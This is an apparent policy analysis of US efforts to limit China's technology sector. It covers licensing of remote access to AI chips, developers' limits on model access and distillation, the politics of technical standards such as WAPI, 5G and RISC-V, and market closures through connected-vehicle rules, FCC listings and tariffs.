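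The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

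Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies to advanced chips and the computers that contain them, even when a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own product. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's existing measure for chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the new threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer of any newer chip. Operators must add up the computing in data centres that work as one system, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer between buildings.

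The table applies these tests to an imaginary data centre in Norway with no other customers from the listed countries.

| Customer | Computing rented | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-up in Shanghai | 500 H100s | No |
| The same start-up | 5,000 H100s | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | 5,000 H100s | Yes |
| Chinese online shop, only to recommend products | 5,000 H100s | No |
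| Carmaker with a German parent | 5,000 H100s | No |

The online shop needs no licence because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which the bureau does not consider a comparable security threat. The exemption matters a great deal to a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

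Chip exporters and data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Those that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". This threat is the bureau's main leverage over foreign operators, because it can't switch off servers abroad but can stop their owners from buying the next generation of chips.

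The rule also requires licences for any sale of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so the rule gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones.

The threshold is low by the standards of the largest AI companies, but a Chinese developer could still train a model like the best of early 2025 without anyone needing a licence. DeepSeek reported that training the model underlying R1 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which has the same processing power as the H100. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. Today's leading models require far more computing.

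### What Congress could add

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend American export law to remote access. He told Congress that renting computing power gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls on chips. The bill has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A Cloud Security Act followed in June 2026, five months before the Commerce Department acted.

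Legislation would still add to the November rule. The rule still works through the export of chips and their transfer within foreign countries, so it seems to leave out chips that American companies install in the United States and rent to Chinese customers. Lawler's approach would cover those rentals too. A statute would also be harder than a rule for a later administration to withdraw. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was withdrawn by a later administration, and the November rule formally rescinds it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* had treated it as a warning sign if a cloud provider helped certain foreign-owned companies train advanced models.

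Another proposal is to require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks do, whether or not Washington forbids the rental. ChinaTalk argues that without such checks the American government can't know how China uses the computing it rents, and so can't tell how well its existing controls work. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already places a similar requirement on Chinese buyers, who must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

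### Access to AI models

Many companies don't need to rent chips, because they can use a finished AI model over the internet. The Commerce Department has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export as long as they can't download it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. The government never enforced that control, and it ended with the rest of the rule.

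Developers therefore set most of the limits on Chinese users themselves. OpenAI began blocking programmers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries it doesn't support. OpenAI also requires some business users to show a government identity document before using certain advanced models. Developers can change these policies much faster than a government can change a law, but they can also relax them when they need revenue.

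Developers have a commercial reason for such bans as well as a security one, because competitors with access to a model can use it for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller ones behave more like them, but they object when competitors distill their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

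Those figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer and suggests why distillation is hard to police. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1. Distillation on this scale can't replace ordinary training, or the chips for it, but it can still be valuable because a model can learn more per word from a stronger model's worked answers than from most internet text. It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, since outsiders can't see their training data and the American companies making the accusations compete with them.

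Customer checks cannot control a model once its developer has released the weights. People who have downloaded a copy can run it, modify it and pass it on, whatever the developer or its government later decides. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, including Moonshot's Kimi series. A Chinese business that loses access to an American model can therefore switch to one nearly as good that no foreign company can withdraw.

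### Keep the rival dependent or cut it off?

Some opponents of a cutoff would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on a cloud service that the United States or its allies could end in a crisis. While the service lasts, it earns money for foreign cloud companies, takes sales away from Huawei, and keeps Chinese engineers writing software for CUDA.

But this leverage is weaker than it sounds. Ending the service doesn't undo past work, and a trained model can stay useful for a long time. Much of the Southeast Asian capacity is under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a cutoff also harms the provider. Most importantly, customers who know they may be cut off prepare for it. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes China's goal as AI that keeps running without outside suppliers, even if its chips use more power and do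 less. An offer of revocable access would have to be unusually credible to change that goal, and the November rule makes such an offer less credible.

Cutting China off from rented computing has the opposite weakness, since it sends customers to Chinese chipmakers. For now, Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to serve many of them, so extra orders would raise its prices and profits before they led to many more chips. Chinese companies that lost 670,000 H100 equivalents of rented computing would have to do without most of it for a while. The argument that a cutoff would backfire will be stronger once Chinese memory makers can supply Huawei in volume, because each lost rental could then become a sale for Huawei.

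This is a reason to restrict large training projects now, while Chinese companies can't easily get the computing elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to restrict everyday uses, which Chinese chips already handle reasonably well. Case-by-case licensing would let the bureau make this distinction and approve some rentals on the condition that the provider reports on them. Nobody outside the government knows yet how many licences the bureau will grant.

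### The cost to cloud companies and their customers

Nscale, a young cloud company, earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from the Singapore subsidiary of China's ByteDance, and that business helped it win contracts worth billions of dollars from Anthropic and Microsoft. Nscale now has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese companies, including one that would lease Tencent 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Deals on this scale now need licences unless an exemption applies.

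Cloud companies that lose Chinese customers can probably find others while computing is scarce. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so American developers should be able to pay for much of the vacated capacity. Replacing those customers would be harder in a slump. Cloud companies also face legal uncertainty about earlier rentals, many of which they had thought lawful. Morrison Foerster says the rule's assertions about the legal status of those rentals are contestable.

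Customers from every country will have to give up some privacy, because a provider can identify the Chinese-owned ones only by asking every customer who owns it. Checking ownership is fairly unobtrusive, but checking what a customer does with the chips is much more intrusive, since a drug company or a bank may not want its cloud provider to know what it is training. Providers can learn something without reading any data, from how many chips a customer uses and how steadily they run, but this may not reliably distinguish a recommender system from a language model. A strict reading of the exemption could push providers into inspecting their customers' work, and some customers would move to clouds that don't.

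### As Chinese chips improve

Limits on remote access are most powerful against a country that depends on foreign chips. If only sales were banned, its companies could still rent the chips they can't buy. Limiting remote access as well would leave them with almost no access to those chips. But such a country may also have few developers who can use a large cluster, so the limits may prevent little use.

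China's AI developers are far ahead of its chipmakers, which makes rented computing especially valuable to them. The limits should therefore have their greatest effect during the substituting stage, when a country has skilled developers but can't yet make enough chips for them. The effect will fade as Huawei's output grows. It could also fade outside China if data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia begin to install Huawei's chips and rent them to Chinese companies. Washington would then have no shipment of American chips to license, and its threat to withhold future shipments would matter only to operators that still wanted American chips.

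Once China supplies itself with chips, American companies could still withhold their best models. That would hurt Chinese businesses only while those models were so much better than Chinese ones that the businesses would otherwise use them despite the risk of losing access.

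## What can technical standards control?

A technical standard is a detailed specification that allows products from different companies to work together. Companies in rival countries may still need this after they stop selling to each other. For example, a phone made in Shenzhen has to connect to a Swedish company's network in Madrid. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) gives the example of shipping containers, which cranes everywhere can lift and stack because manufacturers follow the same dimensions.

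International standards are usually voluntary. Companies follow them because a product that works with nothing else is hard to sell.

### Who writes standards

The engineers who write mobile phone standards mostly work for telecoms companies and meet in an industry partnership called 3GPP, which led the development of the 5G specifications, according to ITIF (2021). The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards cover almost everything from sewing needles to AI, are countries, but most of the experts they send work for companies too. Governments have more influence in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. There are also narrower industry groups, such as the Wi-Fi Alliance.

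A standard usually starts as a proposal from one or more participants. A working group of experts debates and revises it, trying to reach a consensus and sometimes voting at the end. This can take from 18 months to more than three years. Whoever writes the first draft often has an outsized influence on the result. The chair of the working group can too, and although chairs are supposed to be neutral, they often work for companies with a stake in the decision (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021, *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*).

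If experts can't agree on a standard, the standards organisation may publish several versions and let the market choose, as ISO did with containers. Companies can also ignore a standard they think is bad. Many have stopped following the ITU's telecoms standards because they consider its procedures weak and its decisions political.

### Patents and royalties

Many standards include patented inventions. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can make a product that follows the standard without using the patented invention. Owners of such patents generally promise the standards body that they will license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Without that promise, an owner could wait until an industry depended on the standard and then demand an excessive price or refuse to license a competitor.

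Courts often work out a fair royalty by estimating what all the patents in a standard should cost together and then giving each owner a share of that total. Suppose a phone sells for $200 and all its 5G patents together are worth 5% of the price, or $10. A company that owns 12% of the patents would get $1.20 per phone, or $60 million from a manufacturer that sells 50 million phones. If the manufacturer owns 3% of the patents and the other company sells 40 million similar phones, the manufacturer is owed $12 million. The two would probably sign a cross-licence, and the manufacturer would pay only the difference of $48 million.

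Real negotiations are harder because companies declare their own patents essential, and nobody checks the declarations independently. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) estimates that mobile phone patents earn $15 billion to $20 billion a year in royalties, so a dispute over 1% of that total involves at least $150 million a year. LexisNexis sells patent data, which gives it a reason to stress such disputes. It also reports that Chinese courts are gaining influence over worldwide royalty rates, and that patent owners worry about the low rates these courts set. Chinese phone makers can benefit from those rates whether or not they win arguments in standards bodies.

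### Influence without denial

When a standards body adopts a company's design, the company can gain a head start as well as royalties. Its engineers already know how to build the product, so it may reach the market while competitors are still redesigning theirs.

Governments gain another kind of influence when they make a standard a condition of sale. A regulator can require products to pass particular security tests, and companies that helped write the tests are more likely to be ready for them. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to base such requirements on international standards, so that they can't use domestic ones to protect local companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China could get around these rules by getting the ITU to approve a domestic standard, then requiring foreign companies to follow it in China because it is now "international".

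Published standards don't cut a rival off from a technology, because anyone can build a product from them and the promise to license patents fairly covers competitors as well as friends. To deny a rival access, a country needs a standard that is at least partly secret, or one that a single company owns. Nvidia, for example, owns CUDA, which became standard among AI programmers through use rather than through a committee.

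### WAPI, the standard China could not impose

China tried to build a partly secret standard for wireless networks. Early Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break, and in 2001 the Chinese information ministry formed a group of companies and research institutes to develop a safer alternative, called WAPI. In November 2003 the government announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless networking equipment in China unless it followed WAPI. Gao's *WAPI* (2008) explains that the government treated the encryption method as a state secret and gave it to only 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign companies would have to make a manufacturing agreement with one of the 11, many of which were their competitors, and they feared this would expose their designs.

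After protests, Beijing gave foreign companies until June 2004 to comply. Intel said in April that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. The American secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative had already written to two Chinese vice-premiers to object. On 21 April China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, and the United States promised in return to ease export restrictions on some high-tech products.

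China was in a weak position because its customers would have had almost nothing else to buy if foreign suppliers had stopped shipping equipment there. Only one Chinese company, the computer maker Founder, had certified WAPI products by then. Its products were expensive, and its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi devices.

China then asked ISO and the IEC to make WAPI an international standard. The United States refused visas to three of the five members of China's delegation to a November 2004 meeting in Florida. In March 2006, eight of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while 24 of 31 voted for a rival proposal to improve Wi-Fi's security. Some members objected that they could not check WAPI for backdoors because China had not disclosed the encryption method. WAPI was also incompatible with Wi-Fi, and more than 200 million devices could already use the rival standard. China accused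 the American engineering association behind Wi-Fi of unethical lobbying, and some other countries also complained about how intensely it had lobbied them.

The second attempt went better at first. China had published the encryption method in 2006, and most countries that voted in January 2010 supported WAPI, according to the Linux kernel wireless documentation. But the United States and Britain opposed it, and China withdrew the proposal in 2011.

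WAPI had some success for China. From 2009, Chinese regulators allowed Wi-Fi in phones that also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers complied, though few people used WAPI. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, published by the US congressional commission USCC, argues that home-grown standards have also helped Chinese companies negotiate lower royalties on foreign patents.

### Huawei's influence on 5G

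By the time 3GPP began work on 5G, Huawei could offer technology that foreign companies wanted to use. The table shows how the leading companies rank on three measures in LexisNexis's January 2026 report. ZTE's ranks come from MLex (2026), a regulatory news service.

| Company | Number of granted 5G patents | Value of those patents | Technical proposals to 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
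| Qualcomm (United States) | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| LG (South Korea) | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 4th | 3rd | 5th |
| Ericsson (Sweden) | 5th | 5th | 2nd |
| ZTE (China) | 6th | 6th | 6th |

The second column is based on how many countries a company's patents cover and how often later patents cite them. Qualcomm overtakes Huawei on this measure, and two state-backed Chinese organisations, China Mobile and CICT, rank much lower than they do for proposals.

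Huawei is a leader on every measure, but it has not yet made much money from its influence. A Chinese government institute credits it with 12.42% of the patents declared essential to 5G, ahead of Qualcomm's 9.43%, according to a report published by ip fray (2025). If royalties followed that share, Huawei would collect about $1.9 billion a year even on LexisNexis's low estimate of the market. It earned $560 million from patent licences in 2022, and over its history it has paid out about three times as much as it has collected, according to Patently (2025), a patent data company. Cross-licences explain some of the gap, since Huawei sells products that use other companies' patents, and some of its declared patents may not be essential.

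Huawei's critics say that it benefits from political pressure on other Chinese companies. Lenovo voted for a Qualcomm proposal on 5G but switched its vote to Huawei's after a backlash in China, according to Defense One (2021). Lenovo's co-founder then said that Chinese companies should be united. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such instructions break the rules of standards bodies.

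Such cases seem to be rare. Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, made to a government inquiry in 2021. Only one described undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed. Some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of trouble in China, but American standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise much the same in private. In a large technical committee, even a united Chinese vote can't force through a proposal that everyone else opposes.

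### Why counts of proposals mislead

Between 2016 and June 2024, Huawei made 95,411 contributions to 3GPP, compared with 78,046 from Ericsson and 54,892 from Nokia, according to ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors*. The group approved 39% of Huawei's contributions and 37% of each competitor's. These figures show that Huawei's proposals are at least as acceptable as its competitors', but they don't measure whose ideas matter most, because a small correction counts as much as a new way to share the radio spectrum.

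Approval rates also depend on the subject. JETRO (2024), Japan's trade promotion agency, summarizes Chinese data showing that 3GPP approved 26.7% of 5G proposals about radio networks but 72.3% of those about core networks and terminals. A company that worked on radio would typically win far fewer approvals than one that made the same number of proposals about core networks and terminals, but it could easily have had more influence on how 5G works.

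Subsidies make counts even less reliable. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international standards body, which encourages them to submit weak ones. At the ITU, Chinese companies' share of telecoms contributions rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. But many companies ignore the ITU's standards, partly because it receives so many poor proposals.

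Leadership posts are harder to obtain, and China has gained many of them. It led 21 ISO committees and working groups in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest number of any country. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of these posts. At the IEC, China led 15 committees in 2024, while Germany led 38 and the United States 27. The Sydney researchers found that China had fewer posts than its patents and scientific papers would suggest, and that European countries had more.

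Counting by country is also flawed. An American company with offices in London, Frankfurt and Singapore can pay for its employees to join the British, German and Singaporean delegations. Huawei has hired experienced Western specialists to represent it.

### How export controls silenced American companies

When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers risked breaking export law by discussing technology with Huawei's engineers at standards meetings. The department quickly issued a temporary licence for work on 5G standards but did not settle the problem until 2024. The final revision of its rules, published in the Federal Register (2024), describes how each earlier attempt fell short.

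| Date | What American companies could do | What still kept them away |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work with Huawei on 5G standards | The licence was temporary and ended in August 2020 |
| June 2020 | Share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations | The rule did not cover other listed companies, and its definitions were narrow |
| September 2022 | Share the same kinds of technology with most listed companies | More than 400 organisations listed since June 2020 faced other restrictions |
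| July 2024 | Share it with any listed company, outside export law altogether | More sensitive technology still needs a licence |

American companies often could not tell whether a listed company would be at a meeting or whether what they planned to say needed a licence. Some stopped sharing information. One organisation expected its lawyers to bar it from attending any meeting where a listed company might be present. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. Huawei and other Chinese companies could keep making proposals, since American export law did not stop them from talking to Europeans or Koreans.

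The July 2024 rule applies only if the standards body has published or intends to publish the standard. It also covers work after publication, such as testing whether products from different companies connect properly. The department concluded that the danger of losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology with listed companies.

The companies and organisations that complained had an interest in looser rules, and the department received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version. Qualcomm's high position in 5G suggests that the damage was limited in that field, where the temporary licence had come within a week. But even the agency responsible for export controls accepted the complaint. The rules had reduced American companies' influence over standards they would have to follow anyway, while depriving China of little that it needed.

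### RISC-V and the free alternative

Open standards can also make a country less dependent on foreign companies. Every processor has an instruction set, the basic commands that software can give it. Designers usually license one from a company such as Britain's Arm, which charges fees and has to obey export rules. RISC-V, an instruction set managed by an organisation in Switzerland, is free for anyone to use. Georgetown University's CSET says that RISC-V is particularly attractive to Chinese designers who want to rely less on foreign technology.

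China has adopted RISC-V on a large scale. Half of the more than 10 billion RISC-V chips shipped in 2022 came from China, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023). By October 2026, RISC-V had a quarter of the world processor market, according to the Chinese news site 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026). The organisation behind RISC-V had 89 Chinese and 87 American members, each about a fifth of the total, but Chinese members held half of the top-tier places.

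Some American politicians want to restrict American work on RISC-V. In 2023 Marco Rubio, then a senator, argued that China was using it to dodge sanctions and would one day lead the world in chip design. He and other lawmakers wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on it. In a September letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Senator Warner's office (2025) complained that Chinese companies, including Huawei and another company on the Entity List, held nearly half of the seats on the RISC-V board. The office conceded that Chinese participation in open standards may be unavoidable.

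A licence requirement could deny Chinese designers some useful help from American engineers, who find errors, suggest extensions and write software that every RISC-V user can share. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer and former Commerce Department official quoted by Dawn, said that governments rarely regulate open discussion of technology but can do so. An executive at SiFive, an American company that uses RISC-V, told the same newspaper that such a restriction would be like being banned from working on the internet.

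The main problem with a ban is that the instruction set is already public. Chinese companies could keep using and extending it with Europeans and Indians while Americans stayed away, much as happened in standards bodies after 2019. A ban would also conflict with the July 2024 rule, which puts low-level work on a published standard outside export law. Companies still seem to want a single standard. The American company MIPS is working with Chinese companies on RISC-V, and an Alibaba vice-president told a conference in July 2026 that technology companies were still building it together (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*).

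RISC-V also solves only part of China's problem. A free instruction set spares a designer licence fees and the risk of losing a licence, but someone still has to design the processor and manufacture it. A Chinese company with an excellent RISC-V design may still have to wait for SMIC to make it. RISC-V also has little effect on American controls on AI chips, because those chips usually have their own instruction sets.

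### China's strategy and AI standards

In 2018 China's standards agency began a research project called China Standards 2035. It recommended a larger role for industry within a system guided by the state, though many in Washington took the project for a plan to dominate the world's standards bodies. Infighting among Chinese officials kept the government from adopting the recommendations in full. The national strategy that followed in 2021 called for 85% of domestic standards to match international ones. China could meet this target by adopting foreign standards or by persuading the world to adopt Chinese ones, and the strategy does not make clear which the government prefers.

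Western governments have also become more strategic about standards. The United States published a national strategy for standards in critical technologies in 2023. That year it joined Australia, India and Japan in saying that such standards should reflect "shared democratic values". The European Union had adopted a more state-led approach in 2022.

Governments have less scope to use patents to control AI than to control 5G. Phones must use the same radio signals to communicate, but AI models with completely different designs can answer the same question. Formal AI standards therefore tend to concern how companies manage and test their systems. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A company can follow it whether it uses an American or a Chinese model.

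A technical standard can control access only when a government or a large customer requires compliance. A rule that developers must document their training data or let outside testers examine a model, for instance, would exclude companies that could not or would not comply. A Chinese developer might find it harder to comply if Beijing objected to foreign inspectors. But the European Union is finding it complicated to reconcile international AI standards with its own AI Act. China can also write testing rules, and American companies that want to sell there would have to follow them.

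## Can closing the home market slow a maturing foreign industry?

A government can exclude a rival country's products directly, without writing a standard that they fail to meet. Exclusion matters more once the rival exports, because its companies then have sales to lose and their products may end up in another country's power grid or army.

Governments close markets both to keep out equipment that a rival could use for spying or sabotage and to limit the revenue of the rival's companies. A ban can achieve one aim without the other. For example, a ban on Chinese routers could make American networks safer even if it barely reduced the manufacturers' revenue.

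### What lost exports do to costs

A chip factory's machines and research cost the same however many chips it sells, so each chip costs more when sales fall. If fixed costs are F a year, the factory sells Q chips and each additional chip costs v, the average cost is F/Q + v. If the company exports a share e of its output and loses a share s of those exports, the average cost becomes

F / [Q(1 − es)] + v.

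Suppose two chipmakers each sell a billion chips a year. Each has fixed costs of $600 million and spends another 40 cents on every chip. One exports 60% of its output and the other 20%. The table shows the average cost of a chip, using these invented figures.

| Share of exports lost | Company exporting 60% | Company exporting 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $1.04 | $1.01 |
| Half | $1.26 | $1.07 |
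| All | $1.90 | $1.15 |

At a price of $1.20, each company starts with a profit of $200 million. If both lose half their exports, the heavy exporter runs a loss of $40 million a year, while the other still earns $120 million that it can spend on its next product.

A large home market also makes it easier to replace the lost sales. If each company lost half its exports, the heavy exporter would have to sell 75% more at home to make up for it, while the other would have to sell only 12.5% more. Chinese chipmakers probably have room to grow at home, since they supply only about 30% of the chips China uses.

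The example assumes that no one else buys the lost exports. In practice, either company would gain by selling its surplus in a third country at any price above 40 cents, because it has to pay its fixed costs anyway. One country's ban can therefore push down prices elsewhere and take sales from that country's own exporters.

### Connected vehicles

The main American rules on foreign technology in supply chains rest on a 2019 executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) sets out the legal test. The technology must come from a company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.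 The Commerce Department can ban a class of transactions that meet this test or allow some of them on conditions.

The department applied the test to cars that connect to outside networks. It first considered six systems, including battery management, but narrowed the list to two after companies objected. One is the hardware and software that let a car communicate by mobile network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The other is the software for automated driving. Officials feared that China or Russia could collect data from American cars or control them remotely, because both countries can compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services.

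From the 2027 model year, manufacturers may not import or sell cars in the United States with Chinese or Russian software in these systems, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The ban on importing communications hardware starts with the 2030 model year, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year. Companies must declare every year that they comply, and they can apply for permission to make an otherwise forbidden sale.

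The rule also affects carmakers with Chinese owners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department refused to authorise sales by Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by China's Geely group, even though Polestar builds one of its models in South Carolina (Popa 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). Polestar says it must stop selling cars in the country from the 2027 model year (Revell 2026, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*). Volvo, which Geely also owns, received approval (King 2026, *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars*).

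American companies need permission too. Ford applied to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China and has sold in the United States for years, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

Congress may go further with the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Four lawmakers announced an agreement on the bill in early December 2026. The bans would start to take effect in January 2027 (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). They would last until at least 2042, and the Commerce Department could extend them five years at a time (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). Neither chamber had passed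 the bill by 4 December (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026). The House of Representatives plans to vote in the second week of December.

### The telecoms regulator's list

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Listed equipment can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) explains why officials like this tool. Once a qualifying security agency or committee finds a risk, the FCC adds the product without reconsidering the finding, usually by the next business day. Companies may also have to appeal within the FCC before a court will hear them.

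The FCC's list used to name companies, such as Huawei. The agency has since added whole categories of foreign-produced goods, starting with drones in December 2025, followed by consumer routers in March 2026 and power inverters and advanced robots in July. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes a shift away from the Commerce Department's slower supply chain rules.

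The label "foreign-produced" can apply to American companies' products as well as Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that a product generally avoids the label only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. There is an exception for off-the-shelf products. A router that a Californian company designs at home and assembles in Vietnam therefore counts as foreign-produced. The company can apply for conditional approval, but it must submit a plan to make more of its products in the United States, with committed spending and quarterly updates.

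A new listing normally stops only new models. A shop can keep selling a router that the FCC authorised in 2024, while the manufacturer can't introduce a safer replacement without an exemption. This limits disruption but is an odd way to deal with a product that officials consider dangerous. In June 2026 the FCC began to restrict existing models too, banning further imports and marketing of equipment it had listed before 2025, though owners can still use what they have.

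### When the rival is the main supplier

Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, connect the chips in AI data centres. Chinese companies make nearly two-thirds of the world's supply. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that shares in Zhongji Innolight, one of the two largest Chinese makers, fell by as much as 16% in August 2026 on news that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models. The research firm Counterpoint warned that the ban would make Amazon and Microsoft pay more and get less use out of their expensive AI chips.

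The FCC left transceivers out of the final equipment rules it issued in September, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. A narrower bill followed on 25 September. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026) reports that the bill would keep transceivers from Innolight and its Chinese competitor Eoptolink out of sensitive federal systems and give agencies five years to comply. The American suppliers Coherent and Lumentum have competitive products but can't make enough to replace the Chinese ones.

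Closing the market is therefore easiest when a foreign industry already exports but buyers still have other suppliers. Later, that industry has more sales to lose, but a sudden ban does more damage to the country that imposes it. The transceiver bill addresses this by covering only sensitive systems and giving other suppliers time to expand.

Chinese transceiver makers still depend on foreign companies for some advanced components. Washington could deny them those components instead, but this would cut American data centres off from Chinese transceivers.

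### Federal purchases and tariffs on older chips

The defence law for 2023 forbids federal agencies to buy electronic products containing chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, starting in December 2027. A computer maker that sells to the government will have to find out who made even the cheapest chips in its products. The government buys only a small share of the world's electronics, so the direct loss to the three companies should be modest. Their total loss will be larger if manufacturers decide that making separate versions for public and private customers isn't worth the trouble.

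Some lawmakers want similar limits on software. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would stop most federal use of AI models from China and other rival countries. Such a ban would barely reduce revenue from models that anyone can download for free. A downloaded model running on an agency's own computers also doesn't have to send data to its developer. The stronger reason for a ban is that the model might contain flaws that aren't found in testing.

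For older chips, the United States has mainly used tariffs. It doubled its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% in January 2025. That December, after an investigation into China's older chips, the US Trade Representative announced an additional tariff, which starts at zero and is due to rise in June 2027.

The main weakness of a tariff on chips is that many chips arrive inside other goods. A 50% tariff adds 50 cents to the cost of a $1 Chinese chip that an American factory imports for its washing machines. It adds nothing if the chip arrives in a finished washing machine, though the machine may face its own tariff. A tariff on chips alone therefore gives manufacturers a reason to assemble their products abroad.

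Buyers would also need other suppliers, and China already has about half of the world's capacity for older chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, American factories for these chips belong mostly to companies that manufacture their own designs, such as Texas Instruments, so American chip designers without factories rely on Asian manufacturers. Many orders that left China would go to Taiwan, where a conflict with China could interrupt supplies.

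### The record of Huawei and ZTE

The longest recent record of denying customers to Chinese technology companies is in telecoms equipment. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* barred carriers from spending money from its Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service, on equipment from companies the FCC considered a threat, initially Huawei and ZTE. The FCC also runs a "rip and replace" programme that pays small carriers to remove the two companies' equipment, according to the National Law Review.

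Removing equipment was expensive. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved about $5 billion in costs, so carriers could initially recover only about 40%. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion in December 2024. These carriers were mostly small and rural, because the largest American carriers had avoided Huawei for years. The programme protected networks, but the lost American sales can't have hurt Huawei much.

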